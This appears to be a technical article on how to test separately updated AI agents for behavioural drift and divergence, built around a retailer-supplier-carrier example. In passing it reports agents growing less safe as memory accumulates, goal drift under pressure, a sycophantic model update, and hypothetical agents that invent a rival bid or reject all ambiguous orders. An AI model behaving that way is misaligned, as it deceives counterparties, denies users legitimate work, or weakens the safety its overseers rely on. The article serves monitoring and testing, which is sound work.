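# Detecting behavioural drift across independently updated AI systems with isolated and pairwise tests

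## What it means for separately updated AI systems to drift apart

Behavioural drift is a change in how a deployed AI system behaves compared with an earlier version. It is a particular concern for systems built on large language models because their makers revise them often and can rarely predict all the effects. Where several such systems work together and different organisations revise them on different schedules, there is also divergence, which is a growing difference in behaviour between two or more systems.

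Testers look for these changes with isolated and pairwise tests. An isolated test examines one system by itself, usually one input at a time. A pairwise test involves two systems. In a pair comparison, both systems get the same inputs and the tester compares their answers. In a pair trial, they carry out a task together and the tester judges the joint result. The same update can pass one of these tests and fail another, as the example of a small supply chain shows.

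### A buyer, a supplier and a carrier

A furniture retailer orders timber through an AI agent, a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and reads the outcome. The timber supplier's agent agrees prices and confirms dispatch, and a haulage firm's agent quotes for and books the trucks. Each firm built its own agent and decides when to update it. The agents exchange messages through a shared order form with fields for price, quantity and deadline.

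This is slightly ahead of current practice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Walmart already uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, and that freight operators such as DHL use agents from HappyRobot to negotiate carrier rates. In both cases the other party is still human, or mostly so. Once every party uses agents, no firm can by default inspect another firm's agent, its configuration or its logs.

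Reid and colleagues also describe a failure to expect here called semantic divergence, in which two agents use the same field name with different meanings. Suppose that after an update the retailer's agent starts using "deadline" for the day the timber must arrive, instead of the day it must leave the supplier's yard. The supplier's agent still reads the field as a dispatch date. Every message is valid and each firm's own tests can still pass, but the timber arrives late.

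### Drift, divergence and joint failure

That one late delivery involves three separate questions, which we can distinguish with some notation. Let $P_{i,t}(x)$ be the probabilities with which system $i$ at time $t$ gives each possible answer to an input $x$. We use probabilities because a language model can answer the same input differently on different runs. Let $Q$ be a probe set, the inputs that testers use repeatedly to measure behaviour, and let $d$ be a measure of distance between two sets of answer probabilities.

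Has one system changed from its earlier self? Its drift since time 0 is

$$D_i(t) = \text{average over } x \text{ in } Q \text{ of } d\big(P_{i,0}(x),\, P_{i,t}(x)\big)$$

where time 0 marks the reference version, the stored version or stored answers that serve as the standard for later ones. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple special case. They sort each response into a few outcomes (answer, abstain, escalate to a person, authorise an action) and take the share of requests whose outcome differs between one version and the next. If the retailer's agent now escalates 14 of 200 test orders that it used to place by itself, and treats the rest as before, its drift on this measure is 7%. As they point out, the measure misses any change in the content of an answer that leaves the outcome type alone. The new meaning of "deadline" is exactly such a change.

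Do two systems now behave differently from each other? The gap between systems $i$ and $j$ at time $t$ is

$$G_{ij}(t) = \text{average over } x \text{ in } Q \text{ of } d\big(P_{i,t}(x),\, P_{j,t}(x)\big)$$

Two systems diverge when this gap grows beyond its initial value, $G_{ij}(t) > G_{ij}(0)$. The gap's size alone is little evidence of divergence, because some systems ought to differ. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent, for example, have opposite interests in the price. Growth matters most on inputs where the two systems should agree, such as a question about what must have happened by the date in the deadline field.

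To measure whether the systems still work together, let $J(t)$ be the probability that a task ends acceptably when the versions live at time $t$ carry it out jointly. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter, all-or-nothing property. A set of agents is compatible if no arrangement of its members, in any number and any order, gives an unacceptable outcome; where behaviour is random, one can count only outcomes above a chosen likelihood. In the timber chain, only the allowed arrangements matter, and each of these has one buyer, one supplier and one carrier, each in any version still in service. If every firm keeps three versions running, there are 27 combinations.

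The quantities are related, but only loosely. If $d$ obeys the triangle inequality (no detour is shorter than the direct route), then

$$G_{ij}(t) \le G_{ij}(0) + D_i(t) + D_j(t)$$

Two agents that have each moved by no more than 3 points from their own past can end up as much as 6 points further apart than they were. They can also both move a long way in the same direction and be no further apart. The averages put no comparable limit on the damage to $J(t)$, because the messages that arise in joint work may not resemble anything in the probe set. Agents that behave similarly can still fail at joint work. If the buyer's and the supplier's agents both start waiting for the other's confirmation before committing, they may answer every probe identically and never complete an order.

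A nonzero drift value identifies requests that need inspection, as Abbas and colleagues put it, but it does not necessarily indicate a fault, because an update may have improved the outcomes of those requests. Some updates do make things worse, as with the 2025 ChatGPT update that made the assistant sycophantic and the 2026 problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A firm could achieve zero drift by no longer updating its agent, but it would then keep every error the agent already makes. An update is harder to judge when it improves one agent on its owner's measures but lowers $J(t)$. For example, if the supplier's agent becomes better at spotting ambiguous orders and rejects them all, this may please the supplier but leaves the retailer without timber.

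### What can be updated, and who knows about it

Here, an update is any change to a deployed system that can alter its behaviour. New model weights (the numbers set by training) are one example. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts such changes into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer, which is the product or interface through which a user reaches the model. The table adds memory, which matters for agents, and applies the scheme to the retailer.

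| What changes | Examples | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | further training, distillation into a smaller model, lower numerical precision | the model's provider or host |
| Surrounding system | standing instructions, safety filters, tools, retrieval, routing between models, computing budget per answer | the retailer, the provider or the host |
| Surface | a chatbot and a programming interface that behave differently, a switch of model in mid-session | the provider or the host |
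| Memory and stored data | notes from earlier orders, the supplier's catalogue | the retailer's staff, or the agent in the course of its work |

Much of this happens without the retailer seeing it. In ordinary software, a new version of a library has its own number, and the developer chooses when to adopt it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with hosted language models, where the provider can replace weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address. Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it materially affects what users see and the provider does not disclose it. All nine providers they examined offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two publish a central list of which version each general-purpose name currently points to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Customers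 could have learned of those releases from DeepSeek's public notes, but nothing in their own code would have changed.

An AI system's behaviour can change considerably while its model name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed (cited in Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). A dated model name gives better protection, though perhaps not complete protection. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on a GPT-4o version dated August 2024. The effect under study averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs of an identical repeat in June. The paper infers a silent update,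 but the evidence is one small case and OpenAI has not confirmed it. The change may have been in the serving software rather than the weights, though either would count as an update for anyone relying on the endpoint.

Two firms' agents can differ before either firm updates anything, even if both use nominally the same model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering to OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own interface does not. The retailer's and haulier's agents would therefore differ from the start if one firm bought access through Azure and the other through OpenAI.

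### Systems that learn while in use

The notation above treats $t$ as a version, but for some systems it can only be a moment in time. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, in which an evaluation holds until the next release because the system stays the same. If a model's weights change with every user interaction, there is no natural point at which one version ends and another begins, and an evaluation describes a system that has since changed.

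*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Each checkpoint first goes through a suite of evaluations, so there are still distinct versions to test, but at that pace a partner firm that tests once a month would skip well over a hundred of them. Composer's behaviour also shifted in a way the team did not intend. Because the model was not penalised for code it did not write, training pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The team noticed the change in editing rates through monitoring and altered the reward.

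An agent's behaviour can drift even if its weights don't change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents a memory of their own past work, all of it harmless, and tested them on harmful tasks. On a web-browsing benchmark, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 17% to 23% for an agent running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for one running on GPT-4o. When equally long instructions replaced the memories, the rates stayed near their starting values, so the increase came from the content of the memories rather than the length of the prompt. The memories recorded ways to complete tasks and contained little about when to decline. In a household simulation where memory kept growing, none of the seven models tested returned to its initial level of safety. In an earlier experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025),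 a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful instructions also fell, by 45%, after it accumulated memory.

Some commercial agents now have their memory rewritten on a schedule. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", which reviews an agent's past sessions and rewrites its memory between them, either automatically or after a person approves the changes. The retailer's agent could therefore treat the supplier differently on Tuesday than on Monday, even though nobody had released an update. Testers can create their own versions by saving the memory, model name and instructions together at each test. Memory is easier to manage than weights because an operator can read and delete individual entries. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of every memory change and a way to roll back to an earlier state.

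### Changes that only look like drift

An agent can also drift from its goal within a single long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal, exposed them to competing pressures, and measured how far they strayed from it. All the models strayed to some degree, although the best kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting. Unlike drift between versions, this goal drift disappears when the task is restarted. Newer models mostly resist the original pressures, but Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that several of them drifted when they took over a simulated stock-trading job from a weaker model that had already drifted. In the timber chain, a tester should therefore compare two versions at the same point in a negotiation and with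 the same history. Otherwise the tester could mistake the effects of the conversation's length, or of another agent's contribution to it, for the effects of an update.

A system's inputs may change while the system stays the same, which machine-learning engineers call covariate shift or data drift. Suppose the retailer's agent asks a person for approval on 40% of urgent orders and 10% of ordinary ones. If urgent orders go from a tenth of the total to half, the overall approval rate rises from 13% to 25%, even though the agent has not changed. A probe set holds the inputs constant, which helps prevent testers from mistaking a change in the inputs for a change in the agent.

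The literature also uses the term "concept drift", which *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) defines as a change in the relationship between inputs and the desired outputs. For example, a new customs rule could make the agent's answer wrong even though the agent still gives the same answer as before. Isolated tests against the agent's own past behaviour would correctly show no change, because only the desired answer has changed.

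### Telling a change from chance

Because answers vary from run to run, $D_i(t)$ will usually be above zero even for an unchanged system. The difference measured between repeated runs of an unchanged system is the noise floor. Kaplan measured it by asking each of 40 model configurations the same questions twice and scoring the share of acceptable answers. The share typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs.

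A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the system has not changed, and reports a change only if the observed difference would be unusual under that hypothesis. The tester chooses how unusual the difference must be, and this choice sets the false alarm rate, the probability of reporting a change when there is none. The rate is commonly 5%. In Kaplan's check on the unchanged configurations, the test wrongly reported a difference in 2 of 40 cases, or 5%. Anyone judging a drift test should look for such a check, because it shows whether the stated false alarm rate holds in practice.

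Power is the probability that the test reports a change of a given size when there really is one. At a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the smallest detectable change is about 2.8 standard errors, a standard error being the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. Suppose the retailer's agent accepts about 80% of quotes, and a tester puts 200 quotes once to the old version and once to the new. If all the answers are independent, the standard error is 4 points and the smallest detectable change about 11. An update that cut acceptances from 80% to 75% would probably go unnoticed. To halve the detectable change takes four times as many quotes. (Matching the two versions' answers quote by quote usually helps, sometimes a great deal.)

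When a small test detects no change, that is weak evidence that nothing changed. To show that any change is too small to matter, the tester must set a tolerance, which is the largest difference they accept as harmless. They then reverse the usual null hypothesis and assume a change at least as large as the tolerance until the data rule it out. In practice, they compute a 90% confidence interval, a range of values for the true change that fit the data, and check that all of it lies inside the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, an interval from −3 to +2 passes, but one from −9 to +4 fails, even though it includes zero and an ordinary test would have detected no change.

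Statistics cannot determine how much change to tolerate. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference value, without fixing it before the measurements, and that may suit a general survey of a model's behaviour. The retailer could accept a 5-point change in how often its agent opens with a greeting. But if the agent meant "arrive by" and the supplier read "leave by" 5 points more often, one more order in twenty would go out late.

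## Choosing the prompts, the behaviour and the distance to measure

A tolerance of 5 points has no meaning until the tester has specified which behaviour to measure, which prompts to use, and how to express a difference as a number. It is best to write these choices down before running the new version, because a tester who makes them afterwards can usually find one measure that makes the update look harmless and another that makes it look alarming.

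### The probe set

Past orders are the obvious source of probes for the retailer's agent. The tester might take 400 of them, store each with the catalogue and messages that the agent would see, and give the same 400 to every later version, so that the mix of orders stays constant. The tester should also store the answers, because once a provider withdraws an old model, later versions can only be compared with the answers it left.

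However, a fixed set becomes less useful over time. Developers study the failures on it and correct them, so the agent improves more on those 400 orders than on others. Drawing fresh orders by the same rule for each test guards against this overfitting. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a persistent set and a fresh one.

Fresh orders may happen to be harder than the earlier ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses "data noise" for the variation that comes from drawing one set of questions rather than another, equally good one. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if both models always repeat their answers exactly, a new draw of questions would typically move each score by about 5, so the lead of 2 means little. Rerunning a fixed set cannot reveal data noise, because the questions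 never change. A tester who uses fresh orders should run both the old and new versions on them, which is possible only while the old version is still available.

Neither kind of set shows how a system behaves on cases the set leaves out. If one order in 200 carries a heavy penalty for late delivery, a random set of 400 will contain about two. Abbas and colleagues warn that a tiny average loss can be concentrated in rare, severe cases, and they advise breaking results down by consequence as well as frequency. The retailer could add 50 penalty orders to the set and report them separately.

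The wordings used in the probes are also only a sample of the possible ones. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) rewrote maths and research questions in ways meant to preserve the correct answer, then gave both versions to agents built on ten models. For a similar amount of rewriting, paraphrases and swapped synonyms changed the final answer about 20 percentage points more often than reordering, reformatting or adding irrelevant sentences did. The size of that gap is uncertain, because a second AI grader that rechecked part of the data agreed only moderately with the first and found a positive gap in just 20 of 36 configurations. Still, a probe set with one wording per order could easily miss an update that affects only other wordings.

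### What to score

The total score is the simplest measure, but it hides the most drift. Suppose the old and new versions each get 90% of the probes right. They could differ in correctness on anywhere from 0% of the probes, if they fail on the same ones, to 20%, if their failures never overlap. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves the general rule that two classifiers can disagree on at most the sum of their error rates, and points out that accuracy alone does not reveal how much they do disagree.

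Let $a$ be the share of probes that go from wrong to right after an update, and $b$ the share that go from right to wrong. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = a - b, \qquad \text{difference in correctness} = a + b$$

*Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) notes that opposite changes cancel in the first quantity and add up in the second. This cancellation is common. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that $a$ and $b$ are roughly equal when developers compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision. The model's correct answers tend to lead the next-best option by a wide margin, so they seldom change. Its wrong answers have a narrower lead and change more often, sometimes to the right option.

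Scoring each outcome separately avoids the cancellation. It also shows how outcomes changed, for example that 14 orders went from "place" to "escalate". But the categories have to include the behaviour that matters. To catch the new meaning of "deadline", the tester must also record the day the agent expects timber in the yard.

A complete record of outcomes doesn't show how the agent reached them. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) describe two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. After an update, the retailer's agent might still get its usual price, but by inventing a rival bid. To detect this change, the tester must read or score the agent's messages and tool calls.

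Checking only the first of those steps is not enough. Zhang and Guo also compared 1,800 runs of an agent on the Qwen2.5-14B model step by step. They report that the first action stayed the same under paraphrasing, but the agent's written reasoning then moved away from the original run. From the second step to the fourth, the reasoning's similarity to the original was 6 to 9 points lower under paraphrases and synonyms than under changes of presentation. On final answers, the two kinds of rewriting differed by only about 1 point for this model. The experiment shows that two runs can begin with the same action and still diverge, but it put rewritten questions to one unchanged agent, so it did not measure how often an update has this effect.

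### Measures of distance

The outcome disagreement rate is the probability that two versions give different outcomes for the same request:

$$\Pr\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$. Abbas and colleagues propose this measure for their outcome types, and testers can estimate it as the share of probes whose outcome differs between versions. The measure misses changes within a category and counts all other changes equally, so overpaying by £5 weighs as much as overpaying by £5,000 if both change the outcome from "right price" to "wrong price".

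When a system's answers vary from run to run, the tester can compare the probabilities of the outcomes. A common choice for the distance $d$ is total variation:

$$d(P, P') = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{y} \left| P(y) - P'(y) \right|$$

The sum runs over all possible outcomes $y$. If the old version accepts a quote 80% of the time, the new version accepts it 70% of the time, and both otherwise escalate it, the distance is 0.10. For systems that nearly always give the same outcome when a prompt is repeated, the distance is almost equal to the disagreement rate. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Almeida Felicio found the two close on average when comparing 19 language models with their compressed versions.

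Total variation also misses changes within a category, and it needs either the model's own probabilities or many runs per probe. Estimates from few runs are biased upwards. If an unchanged system accepts 80% of the time, the measured distance between two sets of ten runs averages about 0.14, although the true distance is zero. The tester also has to group raw text answers before comparing them, because two long answers are rarely identical and the distance would otherwise be close to its maximum of 1.

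Other measures compare the text itself. The simplest is word overlap, the number of distinct words that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. "The timber must arrive by 3 May" and "The timber must leave by 3 May" share 6 words out of 8, an overlap of 0.75. The first sentence shares only 2 words out of 11 with "Delivery is due on 3 May", an overlap of 0.18. Word overlap therefore rates the harmless paraphrase as a far bigger change than replacing "arrive" with "leave", which would make the timber late. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, warns of both errors, overrating changes in wording and underrating changes in meaning.

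Embeddings deal better with paraphrase. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is

$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is zero when they point in the same direction. (Embeddings can also place many agents in one common space, which is useful for monitoring a group.) Their blind spot is the small but decisive detail. Two long order confirmations that differ only in "arrive" and "leave", or in one digit of the price, will usually have very similar embeddings. A sensible division of labour is to extract the price, date and quantity and compare them exactly, and to use embeddings to find unexpected changes that a person should read. The embedding model must stay the same throughout, or its own update will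 look like drift.

### The noise floor

Interpreting these distances requires knowing the noise floor. Testers often hope to remove it by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, to zero. The model then always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same output each time.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a Qwen3 model, sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

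The cause was the server's arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and the order of addition depends on the batch's size, which varies with how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer can then change too. This fits the finding in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) that such variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. When Thinking Machines switched to software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

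A customer of a hosted model usually cannot make that switch and has to measure the noise instead. Nicholson ran each prompt repeatedly at temperature zero and divided the number of different output texts by the number of runs. The average was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, or about seven different texts in thirty runs. It was still 0.09 for a Llama model run locally with fixed random seeds and one request at a time, where batch size should not matter.

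Noise builds up when an agent takes many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 software tasks. At temperature zero, one agent's success rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then split between "Let me search" and "Let me check". The agent looked in one file in the first run and failed, but searched more widely in the second and solved the task. If a tester had updated the agent between those runs, they could easily have attributed the different results to the update.

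The noise floor also depends on the probes. *Exact on Paper* (2026) compares ordinary serving noise with the effect of a real change to the model, which is storing its weights as 8-bit numbers. The table gives the share of questions on which the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

| Test | Same requests in a different order | Weights stored in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.3–0.4% | 2.6% |
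| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.3–1.6% | 2.5% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.8–1.4% | 4.5% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 5.9–6.3% | 7.1% |

The change on the multiple-choice questions is more than six times the noise. On competition maths it is hard to see, although more answers changed there than on any other test. Long solutions have more points where a close choice can go either way. Short probes with stable answers may therefore be better than difficult ones for detecting an update, as long as they cover the behaviour in question.

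To estimate the floor, the tester runs the reference version on the whole probe set at least twice and measures the distance between those runs with the same metric used to compare the old and new versions. The runs should be at different times of day, so that they include the variation in server load that will also affect the real comparison. The tester should also run the new version more than once, because an update can make a system more or less variable.

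Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose the old version accepts a given quote with probability $p$ and the new one with probability $q$, each run being independent. One run of each will disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two runs of the old version disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two of the new with probability $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of these two floors leaves

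$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

If acceptance falls from 80% to 70% on every quote, the versions disagree 38% of the time. The old version disagrees with itself 32% of the time and the new version 42%, so the excess over the average of these two floors is only one point. If the tester measured only the old version's floor, the excess would appear to be 6 points. If a tenth of the quotes instead switch from certain acceptance to certain escalation and the rest don't change, the average total variation is still 10 points, but the excess disagreement is also 10 points. The disagreement rate therefore detects clean switches well, but it is poor at detecting small shifts in a system whose answers already varied. Running each probe several times and comparing the acceptance rates works better for those shifts.

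### How many probes

Suppose the retailer's tester finds that two versions disagree on 20 of 400 orders, or 5%. The standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 7%. If two runs of the old version disagreed on 3% of the orders, the excess is 2 points with a standard error of about 1.4, treating the two errors as independent. That is too little to rule out chance.

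A tester may see no cases of a rare, serious failure. If a failure happened in 1% of trials, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. So if 300 trials show no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general the upper limit is $3/n$ for $n$ trials, a rule that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the retailer places 2,000 orders a month, a 1% rate means 20 failures a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials without a failure. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 300 orders were urgent, the limit for urgent orders is 5%.

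Repeating a probe is not the same as adding one. If each of $N$ probes runs $K$ times, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{data}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{NK}}$$

where $V_{\text{data}}$ is the variance between probes and $V_{\text{run}}$ the variance between runs of the same probe. More runs shrink only the second term. Four runs of 100 orders are thus worth less than one run of 400, unless the orders are all alike. But repeats can still help a great deal, because Wang found that run-to-run noise is usually the larger part when one compares two models on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable with one run each and no matching. Matching the answers question by question and averaging over runs brought this down to between 2 and 4 points.

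Testing agents can take many repeats. With the typical noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, detecting a 2-point change with 80% power takes nine runs of the 500 tasks per version, and detecting a 1-point change takes 36. These figures apply only to those 500 tasks and leave out data noise, which is the variation that comes from the choice of tasks.

### When the grader changes

Many questions about behaviour, such as whether a reply to a supplier is polite or a refusal is justified, have no exact answer to check against, so testers often have another language model grade the replies. That model is also updated, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that scores can then change while the replies stay the same.

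Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured such shifts on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader raised the scores of the same answers by 0.02 to 0.07 on most criteria. Telling the original grader to be stricter lowered the scores of summaries by 0.10 to 0.23. An evaluator could mistake either shift for a change in the system under test.

To expose the problem, the tester keeps the old answers and has one pinned grader, a version that stays fixed, score the old and new answers together. If the apparent drift disappears, it came from the grader. Suppose the old grader gave the old answers an average of 82 out of 100, and after both the agent and the grader have changed, the new answers get 77. The tester pins the new grader and regrades the old answers, which now get 76. The fall of 5 points splits into two parts:

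$$77 - 82 = \underbrace{(77 - 76)}_{\text{agent}} + \underbrace{(76 - 82)}_{\text{grader}}$$

The agent improved by 1 point, and the grader became 6 points harsher.

Average scores can miss a worse failure, in which a grader stops telling answers apart. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several graders score the same research proposals. One Qwen grader became more lenient but also better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. The new version of a Mistral grader gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still fitted each proposal. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating if the scores have moved but the order has held, and regrading everything or keeping the old grader if the order has changed by more than it does when one version grades twice. They say a grader that no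 longer tells answers apart should not be used.

Their check takes about 200 grading calls, and a much smaller one may miss a shift. In Li's simulations of the Gemini change, regrading one answer from a stored pool of 50 for every 20 new items detected the shift in only 7% of runs. With a pool of 200 and one regrade for every 5 new items, detection rose to 100% for assistant replies and 83% for summaries.

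Pinning is most secure with an open-weight model whose files the tester keeps, since a provider's dated model name may not guarantee identical behaviour. If a provider is about to retire the grader, the tester should have the old and new graders score the same stored answers while both are still available. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how even a fixed grader can stop agreeing with human judgement when the cases change. This might happen if the retailer began ordering a kind of timber that the grading instructions don't mention. Regrading old answers cannot reveal this problem, so people need to grade a sample of the new ones from time to time.

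## Testing one system at a time against its own past

Once the probes, the measure and the grader are settled, an isolated test for drift has three steps. First, the tester runs the probes on the current version and stores the answers as a baseline. After an update, the tester runs the probes again under the same settings. The tester then checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. The stored record should include the answers, model name, instructions, memory, date, temperature, and how much the model may reason before it answers.

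For the last step, a permutation test works with almost any measure of distance. Say the retailer's tester has ten old and ten new answers to each order, and the average distance between old and new is 0.12. If the update changed nothing, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the tester shuffles them within each order and recomputes the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If 8 of those shuffles give a distance of 0.12 or more, the p-value is about 0.008. This is the probability of a distance at least this large when nothing has changed, and it is low enough to report a change at a 5% false alarm rate.

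Confidence intervals need more care if the probe set has several wordings of each order, because answers to different wordings of the same order tend to agree. In Kaplan's data, this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Kaplan corrected for this by resampling whole questions, with all their wordings, when computing the interval.

Checking that the test can detect known drift is also worthwhile. Kaplan did this by fine-tuning models (training them further) on medical advice of which a known share was harmful. An easier option for the retailer's tester could be to lower the order value above which the agent must ask for approval, then see whether the test detects the change. If it misses a deliberate change of that size, it offers little reassurance about accidental ones.

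### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known test of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. On opinion-poll questions, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between versions. Two runs of the same version disagreed on only 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June, so chance cannot explain the difference.

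GPT-4's programs failed more often in June mostly because their format had changed. The June version put triple quotation marks around its code, which display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 52% of the March programs and 70% of the June programs passed. A developer would therefore have seen an improvement only if their software removed the formatting before running the code.

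In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the first version of the study for this and for its choice of numbers. They distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does when given a particular prompt), and argue that the study showed a change only in behaviour. The first version had tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composites, the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Testing only primes had made this switch from one guess to another look like a collapse in mathematical ability.

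Chen and colleagues' later version used 500 primes and 500 composites. The June model still called almost every number composite, so it scored 51%, but the March model now got most numbers of both kinds right. The two teams probably got different results for the March model because they used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. A model that can spot an easy factor and otherwise guesses "prime" would do well on the first set and badly on the second.

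### Model Equality Testing

Benchmarks like these need correct answers and many queries. A change detector doesn't need correct answers, because it tests only whether the system's outputs have changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes detecting change from identifying which model responds at an endpoint, the address to which customers send requests. One identification tool, LLMmap, can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. But its designers chose queries whose answers stay the same after small changes to a model, while a drift test needs queries whose answers change.

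Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from a reference and from the endpoint under test. The reference can be a copy of an open-weight model or the same endpoint's earlier answers. They then take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same character. If $k$ is the average share of matching positions, the test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

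$$k_{\text{old, old}} + k_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,k_{\text{old, new}}$$

If two old answers match at 30% of positions on average, two new ones at 32%, and an old and a new one at 27%, the statistic is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.08. For an unchanged system it would be close to zero. A permutation test gives the p-value.

With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77% against models that the team had compressed or watermarked. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Because the method compares answers position by position, even a one-word greeting added at the start shifts everything after it and can produce a large distance.

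### Log-probability tracking

A language model gives every possible next token a probability before it chooses one, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest of these. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 tokens. Serving noise makes these fluctuate, so they repeat the request and average the values for each token. The test statistic is the average absolute change:

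$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar a_i^{\text{old}} - \bar a_i^{\text{new}} \right|$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$, and $n$ is the number of different tokens that appear. A permutation test again gives the p-value. The letter "x" is unrelated to any task the customer cares about, but it works because further training or compression usually alters weights throughout the model, and those changes affect even the first token after "x". In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example.

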